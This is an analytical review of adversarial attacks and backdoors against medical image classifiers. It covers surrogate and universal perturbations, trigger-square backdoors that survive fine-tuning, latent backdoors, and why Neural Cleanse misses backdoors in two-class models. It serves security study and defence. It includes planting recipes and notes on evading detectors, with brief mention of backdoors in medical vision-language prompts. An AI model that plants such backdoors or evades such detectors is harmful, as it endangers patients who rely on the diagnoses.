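Training the surrogate on different images from the target's weakened the attack in every field. When the two models had the same architecture, the X-ray target's AUC under attack rose from 0.48 to 0.56, the retina target's from 0.44 to 0.56 and the tissue target's from 0.41 to 0.67. Also halving the surrogate's training set raised the retina target's AUC to 0.75, compared with 0.86 without an attack. But when the X-ray surrogate had a different architecture from the target, using different images made almost no difference (0.65 instead of 0.64).

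A small hospital is in a different position, because it has few images and usually needs pretraining. In another test, the target had about 4,000 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 15,000 tissue images, and the attacker had roughly ten times as many from other patients. These are the AUCs when both networks had the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights:

| Field | ImageNet start, no attack | ImageNet start, attacked | Random start, no attack | Random start, attacked |
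|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Tissue | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Private images did little to protect the pretrained retina model. The attack barely affected the random-start version, but its AUC of 0.61 would make it a poor diagnostic tool. The pretrained X-ray model's performance fell much less than in the first experiment, but it still scored below the random-start model under attack, despite scoring above it on unaltered images.

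In these tests, the attacker's images came from the same collection as the target model's. An attacker with X-rays from another hospital, taken on different machines and labelled by different doctors, might do worse.

### One pattern for every X-ray

Bortsova and colleagues' attacks compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation would be more convenient for an attacker, who has to prepare it only once. Hirano and colleagues computed such perturbations for their seven ImageNet networks fine-tuned on children's chest X-rays. The perturbations were almost invisible, with an overall magnitude 4% that of an average X-ray.

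The perturbations changed the prediction for 68% to 82% of the test X-rays in five of the seven networks, compared with 2% to 7% for random noise of the same size. The other two networks, VGG16 and VGG19, gave nearly every perturbed image the same diagnosis. This changed only about half of their predictions because half the test images showed pneumonia, not because the networks resisted the perturbations half the time.

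These patterns hardly worked on other architectures, even though all seven networks had started from ImageNet. A pattern made on Inception-v3 changed about 10% of the other networks' X-ray predictions, and patterns designed to produce a particular diagnosis did no better than chance. So pretraining doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. A single pattern used on every image probably has to exploit the details of one network more closely than a change computed for each image does.

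Hirano and colleagues also tried to reduce this vulnerability with further training. They computed ten patterns against Inception-v3, added them to half the training X-rays, trained the network further and then attacked it with a new pattern. They repeated this cycle five times. The share of changed predictions fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but by then the attacked network classified most X-rays as normal. The defence worked better against patterns designed to make the network predict pneumonia, whose success rate fell from about 95% to the 50% expected without an attack.

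### Computing the pattern from everyday photographs

An attacker needs medical images to make those patterns, but hospitals keep these images private. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used 100,000 ImageNet photographs instead, converting them to greyscale for the X-ray task. They reasoned that a network fine-tuned from ImageNet might still respond similarly to photographs and X-rays.

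The method feeds each photograph to the medical model, which can only output "pneumonia" or "normal", even for a picture of a dog. It then adjusts the pattern to push the output towards the attacker's chosen class. The table shows the share of test X-rays that each model assigned to that class, with the result for random noise of equal strength in brackets. The flip rates are estimates from the formula in the first section, using the random-noise result as the baseline.

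| Network | Pushed to "normal" | Estimated flip rate | Pushed to "pneumonia" | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.6% (55.7%) | 95% | 60.0% (45.0%) | 27% |
| ResNet50 | 100% (54.4%) | 100% | 75.3% (46.1%) | 54% |
| VGG16 | 95.7% (54.8%) | 90% | 72.3% (44.1%) | 50% |

The attack could make the model miss nearly every case of pneumonia, but could make it wrongly diagnose pneumonia in only about a quarter to a half of healthy patients. Photographs from Open Images, another public collection, gave similar results.

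The asymmetry arises because the models labelled about 80% of the photographs "pneumonia". An attacker targeting "normal" therefore has many photographs to correct, and each correction strengthens the pattern. If the target is "pneumonia", most photographs already get that label, so the method rarely updates the pattern and it stays weak.

This gives healthy patients no lasting protection, because patterns computed from X-rays made the models label at least 97.8% of images "pneumonia". Minagi and colleagues suggest that choosing photographs with a better balance of predicted labels might strengthen the attack, but they did not test this.

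The attack uses photographs in place of private medical data, but it still requires the weights of the fine-tuned medical model. Minagi and colleagues computed each correction through that model, so downloading the ImageNet source model would not have been enough. They argue that attackers will often have the weights, because developers publish models such as COVID-Net, which detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and hospitals may exchange models to avoid exchanging patient data. They also suggest that an attacker might estimate unpublished weights, since so many medical models start from the same few networks, but they did not demonstrate this.

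### The same attack without pretraining

Minagi and colleagues repeated the untargeted version of their attack on Inception-v3 networks trained from random weights, which took six times as many passes through the data as training from pretrained weights. The X-ray network trained from random weights was about as accurate as the pretrained one (97.8% against 97.6%).

The photograph-based pattern changed about 50% of the pretrained network's predictions. It changed only 22.2% of the random-start network's predictions, even at double the strength, while random noise changed 0.4%. Starting from random weights therefore weakened the attack considerably but did not stop it.

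Patterns computed from X-rays were also less effective against the random-start network. Even at doubled strength, they changed 45.9% of its predictions, compared with 81.7% of the pretrained network's predictions at the original strength in Hirano and colleagues' test. This suggests that pretraining made the network more sensitive to universal perturbations in general, not only to those made from photographs. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to a controlled white-box test on medical images, but it compares single networks.

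Other kinds of image gave mixed results. The random-start skin cancer network resisted the photograph-based pattern better than the pretrained one, but it was also less accurate (79.2% versus 87.7%). On cross-sectional retinal scans, a double-strength photograph-based pattern changed 75.3% of the random-start network's predictions, slightly more than a pattern made from the scans themselves did. Photograph-based patterns had changed 40% to 60% of the pretrained network's predictions, but at normal strength, so it is unclear whether random weights helped.

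### Are medical models easier to attack than others?

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, concluded that medical image models can be easier to fool than natural image models. They trained ResNet-50 networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, and gave the attacker full access to them. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three types of image. On natural images, they say, attacks often need changes of more than eight levels.

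Medical models may be easier to fool for two reasons. Medical images have complex textures, which may draw the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the disease. Networks designed for ImageNet may also be too large for simpler medical tasks. Such a network can fit the data in a way that makes its error rise steeply after a tiny change to the image.

The comparison with natural images is weak. The figure of eight levels comes from another study and refers to targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out. Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, and most of their models had only two classes. Their two-class X-ray model also performed poorly. Its accuracy was 94% but its AUC was only 0.61, which suggests that it mostly predicted "no finding" on a test set with few cases of disease.

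Bortsova and colleagues reply that an attacker who has only a surrogate model has a harder task. In their tests, the changes became visible before the attack reached its full effect. A change of 1% of the brightness range was already faintly visible on X-rays but almost invisible on retinal photographs, so the size of the change alone does not show which field is easier to attack unnoticed.

Their reply is convincing for networks trained from random weights, the only kind they used to study the strength of the change. It is less convincing for pretrained networks, because their own subtle attack completely reversed the pretrained retina model's ranking.

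Neither side of this exchange shows that pretraining explains the difference between medical and natural images. Ma and colleagues' networks all started from ImageNet, so they had no networks without that pretraining for comparison. Chen and Luo (2024) go further in *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, blaming medical models' vulnerability on the mismatch between ImageNet photographs and medical images, partly because of Ma and colleagues' findings. They added small networks that give medical images more natural colours and textures before a pretrained network classifies them, and report that attacks then succeeded less often. This may be a useful defence, but it doesn't show that the mismatch caused the vulnerability, because the added networks change the model in other ways too.

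Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could identify the altered images with an AUC above 0.98, because the attacks produced unusual values in the network's later layers. A detector trained on one attack also recognised images altered by the others. Bortsova and colleagues warn that attackers who know about a defence can often find a way to evade it.

General statements about chest X-ray models deserve caution. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and found that each used only one X-ray dataset and nine tested only one architecture. In their own tests, with three datasets and seven models, apparent robustness varied with the dataset, the architecture and the way they measured it, and some models were resistant. They also argue that a plain success rate treats all errors alike, although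 confusing two diseases that need similar treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatment. Bortsova and colleagues also used only one X-ray dataset, so their figures of 0.31 and 0.48 may not hold elsewhere.

### Fragile patterns from ImageNet and from the medical images

The clearest white-box comparison of pretrained and random-start networks uses no medical images. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on seven datasets. On two of them, pretraining barely improved accuracy, so the networks differed only in their starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both networks were about 95% accurate, but a very faint attack reduced the random-start network to 57.3% and the fully fine-tuned pretrained network to 1.3%. On noisy pictures of letters, the random-start network kept 99.9%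 accuracy under attack, while the fine-tuned one fell to 2.9%.

The advantage on photographs mostly disappeared when Zhang, Sang and colleagues made the attack four times as strong. The random-start network's score then fell to 1.1% on CIFAR-10, but was still 95.7% on letters. Random weights can therefore force an attacker to use a stronger attack, but it doesn't have to be much stronger on photographs.

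They then tested where the weakness came from by computing universal perturbations on the ImageNet source model and adding them to images from the new tasks. The perturbations clearly harmed the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the random-start ones, which indicates that the fine-tuned networks had inherited specific weaknesses. The fine-tuned networks also lost more robustness on tasks that differed more from ImageNet. If that holds for X-rays, Chen and Luo may be right about the mismatch.

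However, medical images have fragile patterns of their own. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks from random weights on five medical datasets. Attacks that changed the images by up to four brightness levels reduced accuracy to 0.04% or less. Adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% accuracy under attack, but were up to 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

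An ingenious experiment explains why random weights gave so little protection:

1. Train a network normally on medical images.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this network assigns it to a randomly chosen class.
3. Relabel the image with that class, so that to a doctor it looks unchanged but wrongly labelled.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

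The visible signs of disease no longer matched the labels, so the new network could learn only from the faint alterations. It still identified pneumonia with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Medical images must therefore contain patterns that people can't see, that help with diagnosis and that a tiny change can reverse. A network will learn these patterns from X-rays even without ImageNet pretraining.

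Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so the numbers may differ for full-size X-rays.

### Models pretrained on medical images

Minagi and colleagues suggested that pretraining on unlabelled medical images might avoid the weakness. Developers of pathology models have since done this on a large scale, but adversarial examples made against one of their models can also fool the others.

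Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven pathology models, each pretrained on large collections of tissue images. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on top to recognise nine kinds of tissue from the bowel. They computed one faint pattern to move the features of one model, UNI2-h, as far as possible from their usual values.

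The pattern reduced the UNI2-h classifier's accuracy to 12.3%, about the same as guessing among nine classes. It also worked on the six models that the researchers had not used to make it. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. To make the pattern work on other models, Wang, Yang and colleagues randomly hid parts of the images and switched off parts of UNI2-h while computing the pattern, so that it could not depend on details specific to that model. Without these steps, the pattern reduced accuracy more on UNI2-h and less on the others.

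The same pattern lowered accuracy by only about 20% on tissue images from a different collection. The study also compares pathology models only with each other, not with ImageNet networks, so it doesn't show whether medical pretraining is safer than ImageNet pretraining.

Large models that answer questions about medical images can also be fooled. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that such models were only 25% to 26% accurate under attack after ordinary medical fine-tuning. With adversarial fine-tuning, one version's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 84.5% under attack.

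How a developer adapts a medical model may matter as much as its pretraining. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested models that outline organs and tumours, using images with faults that occur without an attacker, such as noise. Models adapted with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights frozen, lost nearly twice as much performance as those adapted with full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning under deliberate attacks on models for everyday images.

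## Does a backdoor in an ImageNet model survive retraining on X-rays, aerial images and faces?

A backdoor in an ImageNet model often survives full fine-tuning on X-rays, aerial images and faces. In the main study, the trigger still had a strong effect on X-rays and faces in seven of ten architectures and almost no effect in the other three. But the attacker could not choose which diagnosis the trigger would produce. On aerial images, the success rates greatly overstate the trigger's effect in some networks.

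### Early tests on closely related tasks

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to classify US traffic signs as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the signs in some of the training images and gave each of those images a random wrong label. The trained network correctly classified 86.4% of signs without the square but only 1.3% of signs with it.

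They then adapted this network to classify Swedish signs into five classes, as a user unaware of the backdoor would. They froze the convolutional layers and trained the three layers above them from scratch on clean images. As a control, they did the same with a backdoor-free network trained on US signs.

| Source model | Accuracy on Swedish signs | Accuracy with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
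| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The square cost the network with the backdoored source 13.3 points of accuracy and the control 2.5, so part of the backdoor got through.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor. They found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the square was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before handing the network over. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the square and 68.3% on signs without it. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened version. Multiplying the weights by 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%, at which point a user would probably notice that something was wrong with the network.

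This test favoured the attacker because the two tasks are very similar and the neurons that detect the square were in frozen layers.

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, kept the retraining task even closer to the original. They used COVID-Net, a public model that classifies chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. They split its dataset in half, planted backdoors using about 7,000 training images from one half, and retrained the backdoored models on clean images from the other. Before retraining, a small pale square in the corner of an X-ray made the models predict the attacker's chosen class at least 99.3% of the time. After retraining, the rate was 80.7% when the chosen class was normal, 73.3% for COVID-19 and 60.0% for other pneumonia.

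A third of the test images already belonged to each class, so these rates correspond to flip rates of roughly 71%, 60% and 40%. A backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer did not survive at all. After retraining, the network misclassified about 11% of the images with the square, and it got about 13% wrong without it. (The published table has these figures in the wrong columns, as its text makes clear.)

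COVID-Net had the same three classes before and after retraining, so an attacker who wanted the model to predict "normal" still got that prediction afterward. An ImageNet model has no "normal" class to target.

### Ten ImageNet networks and four new tasks

In their 2022 study, *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*, Matsuo and Takemoto tested an attacker who doesn't know what the downstream model will be for. They downloaded ten clean ImageNet networks and planted a backdoor in each:

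1. They picked 100 training photographs from each of the 1,000 classes.
2. They put a white square of 5 × 5 pixels near the lower right corner of 10,000 of them. The square covers less than 0.05% of the picture.
3. They labelled those 10,000 photographs "tench", which is a kind of fish.
4. They trained the network on all 100,000 photographs for ten passes.

The backdoored networks labelled about 95% of triggered photographs "tench", compared with 0.1% for the clean ones. On ordinary photographs, eight of the ten were about as accurate as before, but the error rates of VGG-16 and VGG-19 rose by about 20%.

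Matsuo and Takemoto then fully fine-tuned each network on clean images for four tasks:

- chest X-rays, showing pneumonia or normal (1,800 training and 540 test images)
- aerial photographs in the five AIDER classes (3,446 and 2,125)
- faces, showing George W. Bush or one of 11 other people (840 and 220)
- faces of minors or adults (2,073 and 700)

They also retrained the ten clean ImageNet networks in the same way and tested them with the same white square. Here are the attack success rates for seven of the architectures, with the rate for the clean source in brackets:

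| Network | X-rays | Aerial | Bush or not | Minor or adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 100% (48.9%) | 98.4% (71.8%) | 100% (50.0%) | 99.7% (51.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 100% (50.9%) | 99.3% (71.9%) | 99.5% (49.1%) | 93.6% (52.7%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.3% (53.5%) | 99.2% (70.4%) | 99.5% (50.0%) | 88.4% (51.3%) |
| DenseNet-201 | 97.9% (51.3%) | 75.6% (71.3%) | 99.5% (50.5%) | 96.6% (51.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4% (50.2%) | 85.8% (71.5%) | 85.5% (50.5%) | 89.6% (53.0%) |
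| VGG-16 | 56.9% (54.8%) | 69.6% (71.2%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 52.7% (51.3%) |
| MobileNet | 50.2% (48.5%) | 72.8% (70.9%) | 51.4% (50.0%) | 59.1% (36.6%) |

A developer who tested these models only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. Xception misclassified 4.1% of clean X-rays when retrained from the backdoored ImageNet model and 3.5% when retrained from the clean one. DenseNet-201 had a lower error rate with the backdoored model (1.3%) than with the clean one (2.0%).

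### What the rates mean on aerial images

The baseline correction from the first section matters most in the aerial column, because nearly three quarters of the test images are normal and the trigger favoured "normal". For Xception it gives

(98.4 − 71.8) ÷ (100 − 71.8) = 26.6 ÷ 28.2 ≈ 94%

The same calculation, with the clean-source network's rate on the same triggered images as the baseline, gives about 50% for ResNet-50 and 15% for DenseNet-201. So a success rate of 75.6% means that the trigger hid only about one emergency in seven.

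The formula assumes that images already in the attacker's class stay there, but the estimate for Xception hardly depends on this. The test set has 1,540 normal images and 585 emergencies, and Xception classified about 2,091 triggered images as normal. At most 1,540 of those were actually normal, so Xception missed at least about 551 of the 585 emergencies, which is again 94%.

The estimate for DenseNet-201 depends on how many normal images the trigger pushed into the disaster classes. The network classified about 1,606 triggered images as normal, so it missed at least 66 emergencies, or 11%. If the trigger also pushed 100 normal images into disaster classes, the network missed 166 emergencies, or 28%. Separate counts for each class would give the exact number.

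Using another network as the baseline can also mislead. For MobileNet on the age task, the formula gives a flip rate of 35%, although the success rate is only 59.1%. The flip rate is that high mostly because the clean-source MobileNet was heavily biased towards "minor" and classified only 36.6% of the images as "adult". The backdoored-source MobileNet misclassified 12.4% of ordinary images. If nearly all those errors were minors classified as adults, it would have classified about 60% of the faces as "adult" without any trigger. Its result is therefore not evidence of a working backdoor.

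### The attacker doesn't choose the class

The retrained model has no "tench" output, so after the attack Matsuo and Takemoto took the class with the highest success rate as the new target. This slightly overstates the success of a trigger that does nothing. With two classes the rates add up to 100%, so the higher one is always at least 50%. The choice hardly matters for a rate of 100%, but it means the result doesn't show that an attacker can pick the target class in advance.

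On X-rays, the trigger made Xception and InceptionV3 output "normal", which would hide pneumonia. It made the other five susceptible networks output "pneumonia", which would cause false alarms. On faces, it made six of the seven output "someone else" and one, Inception-ResNetV2, output "Bush". So the trigger would usually have helped Bush avoid recognition rather than helped someone else pass for him. On the age task, it made four of the seven output "minor" and three output "adult".

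One would expect this if the network keeps its internal response to the square and the new last layer, which is retrained without the square, assigns that response to a class more or less by accident. Matsuo and Takemoto also planted backdoors in InceptionV3 with four other labels (great white shark, timber wolf, face powder and burrito), and the success rates after retraining were similar, which fits this explanation.

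On aerial images, every network favoured the class "normal", which is the worst outcome for a rescue service. The training data may explain this. About two thirds of the training images were normal, and although Matsuo and Takemoto gave each one only 0.35 of the weight of an emergency image, "normal" still had more total weight than any other class. A network that receives an unfamiliar signal may fall back on its most common answer. But the selection rule also favours "normal", because that class starts at about 71% and a modest push towards "flood" would not have replaced it.

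An attacker who can submit one or two triggered images to the finished model could find out which class the trigger pushes predictions toward, and so whether the backdoor is useful to them. Submitting images would not let them change that class.

### Poisoning the X-rays instead

An attacker who can tamper with the hospital's own training images can choose which disease the backdoor targets. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14. They added a few black pixels to 40% of the training images and labelled those images with the target disease.

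They counted success only on triggered images from patients who did not have that disease, so their figure is close to a flip rate. It reached nearly 100% for every trigger they tried, from a single pixel to a 4 × 4 square, though the smaller triggers were less reliable during training. The network backdoored with a 3 × 3 trigger had an AUC of 0.851 on clean images, compared with 0.846 for a network trained on clean data. The trigger also worked when they moved it to random places in the image.

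The attack needs much more access than publishing an ImageNet model does, and anyone who inspects the training set can find the altered images. Nwadike and colleagues also showed that the trigger can be located with Grad-CAM, a standard tool that draws a heat map of the regions that influenced a prediction. On a clean X-ray it highlighted the middle of the lungs, and on the triggered version the highlighting shifted towards the black pixels. A radiologist might notice that, but only while looking at a triggered image. Matsuo and Takemoto caution that an attacker can train a model to produce innocent-looking heat maps.

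Developers face a similar risk when they keep a large medical model fixed and train only a short prompt, a set of learned inputs that steer the model. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in such prompts for four medical models on six X-ray and tissue datasets, and recommends auditing adapted prompts before clinical use.

### Do small networks escape?

The trigger failed in VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet. Matsuo and Takemoto argue that the other networks have far more weights than the tasks need, so a backdoor can sit in spare capacity that retraining barely changes. They say small networks have no spare capacity, and suggest using simpler models as a defence.

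Keras's published parameter counts for these networks contradict this. The flip rates below are estimates from the same formula, with negative values shown as 0%.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Layers as Keras counts them | Flip rate, X-rays | Flip rate, aerial | Flip rate, Bush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 105 | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.1 | 242 | 92% | 97% | 99% |
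| DenseNet-169 | 14.3 | 338 | 100% | 22% | 97% |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 402 | 96% | 15% | 99% |
| Xception | 22.9 | 81 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| InceptionV3 | 23.9 | 189 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 107 | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| Inception-ResNetV2 | 55.9 | 449 | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 16 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 19 | 7% | 0% | 1% |

The two VGG networks are the largest of the ten, and VGG-16 has 17 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121. Most of VGG-16's weights are in two very wide layers near the output, but even without them it has about 15 million, more than DenseNet-121. Size also doesn't predict how well the trigger worked in the networks that kept it. ResNet-50 is three times as large as DenseNet-121 but had lower flip rates on all three tasks in the table.

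The VGG networks are large but shallow, so depth rather than size might be the real factor. Whether depth fits the results for all ten networks depends on which MobileNet the study used. Its methods section lists MobileNetV2, which has 105 layers by Keras's count, more than Xception. Its results table lists "MobileNet", and the original MobileNet has 55. If the study used the original, the three networks that escaped are also the three shallowest.

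The VGG networks also lack batch normalisation, which the other networks have. This step rescales each feature using averages over the training images, and without it the same learning rate can disturb a network much more. Matsuo and Takemoto used a rate of 0.001 for every network, both when planting the backdoor and when retraining, and planting it clearly reduced ImageNet accuracy only in the two VGG networks. Retraining may then have moved their weights far enough to erase the backdoor. That would not explain MobileNet, which has batch normalisation, but MobileNet may have lost the backdoor because it is small. Raghu and colleagues found that the lower layers of small networks change more during training than those of ResNet-50.

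Nobody has tested these explanations on this backdoor. Two easy first steps would be to repeat the experiment with a version of VGG-16 that includes batch normalisation and to measure how far each network's weights moved. Until the explanations are tested, developers who choose a network for its size can't assume that it is safe.

If there were a reliable way to pick networks that lose the backdoor, using them might reduce accuracy only a little. In Matsuo and Takemoto's tests, MobileNet misclassified 2.4% of X-rays, 2.8% of aerial images and 0.9% of faces, about the same as the networks that kept the backdoor. They doubt, however, that simple models are accurate enough for real use.

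### How much retraining did the backdoor survive?

The retraining datasets were small. Planting the backdoor took about 15,600 training steps of 64 images each, while one pass takes about 113 steps of 16 images for the X-rays and 53 steps for the Bush photographs. A hospital that retrains on 200,000 X-rays would give the network many more chances to lose the backdoor.

There is some evidence that longer retraining helps remove a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that fine-tuning a German traffic sign network on Belgian signs slowly removed a *BadNets*-style backdoor. A backdoor that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass through the data.

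*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports weaker backdoor transfer under full fine-tuning than Matsuo and Takemoto's study does. It tested several architectures that had been trained on ImageNet with a backdoor and then retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor consistently transferred when only the last layer changed. It transferred less when every layer changed, and all the architectures other than ResNet-18 seemed more resistant. One possible reason is dataset size, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, at least 14 times as many as any of Matsuo and Takemoto's tasks. Another is that these networks acquired the backdoor during their original ImageNet training, whereas Matsuo and Takemoto's acquired it in a short extra round afterwards.

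Matsuo and Takemoto report a single figure for each network and task, with no error bars. This hardly matters for the largest effects, because the choice of test images can't turn a rate of 50% into one of 100%, even with only 220 faces. It matters more for comparisons between networks. ResNet-50's flip rate of 75% on X-rays might have been 50% or 100% if the last layer had started from different random weights. DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 kept the backdoor well except on aerial images, and those failures might also have been due to the random start.

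Results can vary widely between training runs. Nwadike and colleagues trained every network four times and tested the networks trained on clean data with X-rays that contained the trigger. At their worst point in training, these clean networks predicted the target disease in 57% of the images, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between the four runs. The backdoored networks hardly varied, so a strong backdoor may give more consistent results than its clean controls. A backdoor that has partly faded during retraining could be as consistent as a strong one or as variable as the controls.

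All of this concerns an ordinary backdoor that wasn't designed to survive retraining. Attackers who plan for retraining can make a backdoor more likely to survive it, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one that fine-tuning activates.

### Why Neural Cleanse found nothing

Matsuo and Takemoto also tested whether a standard detector could find the backdoor in the retrained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 models. It flagged none of them on any task, and they concluded that such backdoors are difficult to detect. For three of the four tasks, however, the detector could not have flagged any model.

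The detector, Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting a clean network to classify an arbitrary picture as a stop sign takes a large change to the picture. If a small sticker is enough to do this in a backdoored network, the smallest change that produces "stop sign" can be no larger than the sticker.

The search doesn't require anyone to know the trigger. For each class, it looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and determines how far the pattern covers the original image x:

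altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The program adjusts p and m to minimise

error in predicting the chosen class + λ × (sum of the mask values)

where λ controls how strongly it prefers small masks. It tunes λ so that the pattern still sends over 99% of clean images to the chosen class. After doing this for every class, it has one mask size per class and looks for one that is abnormally small:

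anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a network has five classes with mask sizes of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95, the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and the MAD is 5. The index for the last class is 75 ÷ (1.4826 × 5), or about 10, so the class with the mask size of 20 is very suspicious.

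Wang, Yao and colleagues tested their backdoor detection method, Neural Cleanse, on six backdoored networks with 10 to 2,622 classes. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2.

With only two classes, the calculation cannot single out a backdoored class, because two mask sizes are always equally far from their median. If the sizes are 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both are 40 away from it, so the MAD is 40 and the index is 40 ÷ (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Sizes of 1 and 1,000 also give 0.67. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, even one with a perfect backdoor, and the X-ray task and both face tasks have two classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor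 Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, note that other detectors of this type have the same limitation, and propose a statistic that works with two classes.

Only the aerial result is informative about the backdoor, because that task has five classes. Matsuo and Takemoto offer two reasons for the failure. One is that their trigger covers less than 0.05% of the image, compared with about 1% or more in the original tests. This is not very convincing, because by the detector's logic a smaller trigger means a shorter shortcut, which should stand out more. The explanation could still be right if the search has trouble finding such a small patch.

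Their other reason, that the networks are large and complex, has better support. Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four large architectures, each trained on small photographs and, separately, on German traffic signs. Their simple trigger covered 3.5% of the image and worked nearly 100% of the time. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases, a VGG-19 trained on photographs. It flagged both networks in two cases and neither in five. As the networks got deeper, the gap between clean and backdoored networks narrowed, and the reconstructed triggers looked less like the real one.

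Matsuo and Takemoto ran the detector only on the retrained models. A developer could instead run it on the downloaded source model before retraining. An ImageNet model has 1,000 classes, so the arithmetic problem disappears, and the backdoor is still at full strength. The search is slow because it has to run once for every class. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 5.2 hours for a fairly small face network with 1,283 classes, though a shortcut that fully examines only the most suspicious classes cut this to 1.3 hours. The detector often failed on deep networks in Qiu and colleagues' tests, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

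## Can a backdoor be designed to survive retraining, and can it be found and removed?

An attacker who can foresee the new task can design a backdoor that survives full fine-tuning on clean images, and most existing defences fail to find or remove it. But the best attack of this kind stopped working when the developer's images looked very different from the attacker's, and one detector found the backdoor in every backdoored CLIP model tested. The original tests of the attack did not include chest X-rays, AIDER or faces.

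### Why retraining erases some backdoors

Clean images don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them removes a backdoor only as a side effect. How long the backdoor lasts therefore depends on where it is in the network.

Retraining leaves a backdoor in frozen layers intact. In layers that change, a backdoor lasts longer if it depends on features the new task also needs. Training tends to preserve those features because losing them would cause errors on ordinary images.

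This explanation is compatible with Matsuo and Takemoto's suggestion that backdoors survive in spare capacity, which may be protection enough when retraining is short.

### Latent backdoors in frozen layers

An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to one of the source model's outputs, which the developer discards when retraining the model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Regula Sub-rosa* with a *latent backdoor*, which ties the trigger to the internal features of a class that the source model doesn't yet have.

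Suppose an attacker wants to pass as a particular employee of a company that plans to build a face classifier. The attacker alters a public face model so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers at an inner layer as the employee's face does. The public model has no output for this employee, so testing its outputs doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the company adds the employee as a class, training links those numbers to the employee's name. The attacker has chosen the class in advance, which was impossible in Matsuo and Takemoto's study.

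Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks in which the developer froze the layers that the attacker expected. The trigger worked on 96.6% of handwritten digits and on every image of traffic signs, faces and irises. The face and iris classifiers started from VGG-Face rather than an ImageNet model. The attacker needed at most 50 pictures of the target, and with a single photograph the attack on faces still succeeded 92.4% of the time on average.

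The attacker's pictures could come from a different source than the developer's. In one test, the attacker cropped a person's irises from headshots found online, and the trigger worked 90.8% of the time on a classifier trained on phone photographs of eight volunteers. The attack left one visible sign, a drop in accuracy on the main face task. The classifier was 91.8% accurate when built from the backdoored model and 97.4% when built from the clean one.

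The attack works only if the developer freezes the layers before the one the attacker used. On faces, its success fell to 0% whenever retraining changed any of those layers. *Poison-then-Hide* reports a drop from 99% to 0% when the developer retrains every layer. Retraining more layers also lowered the face classifier's accuracy, because the developer had too few images.

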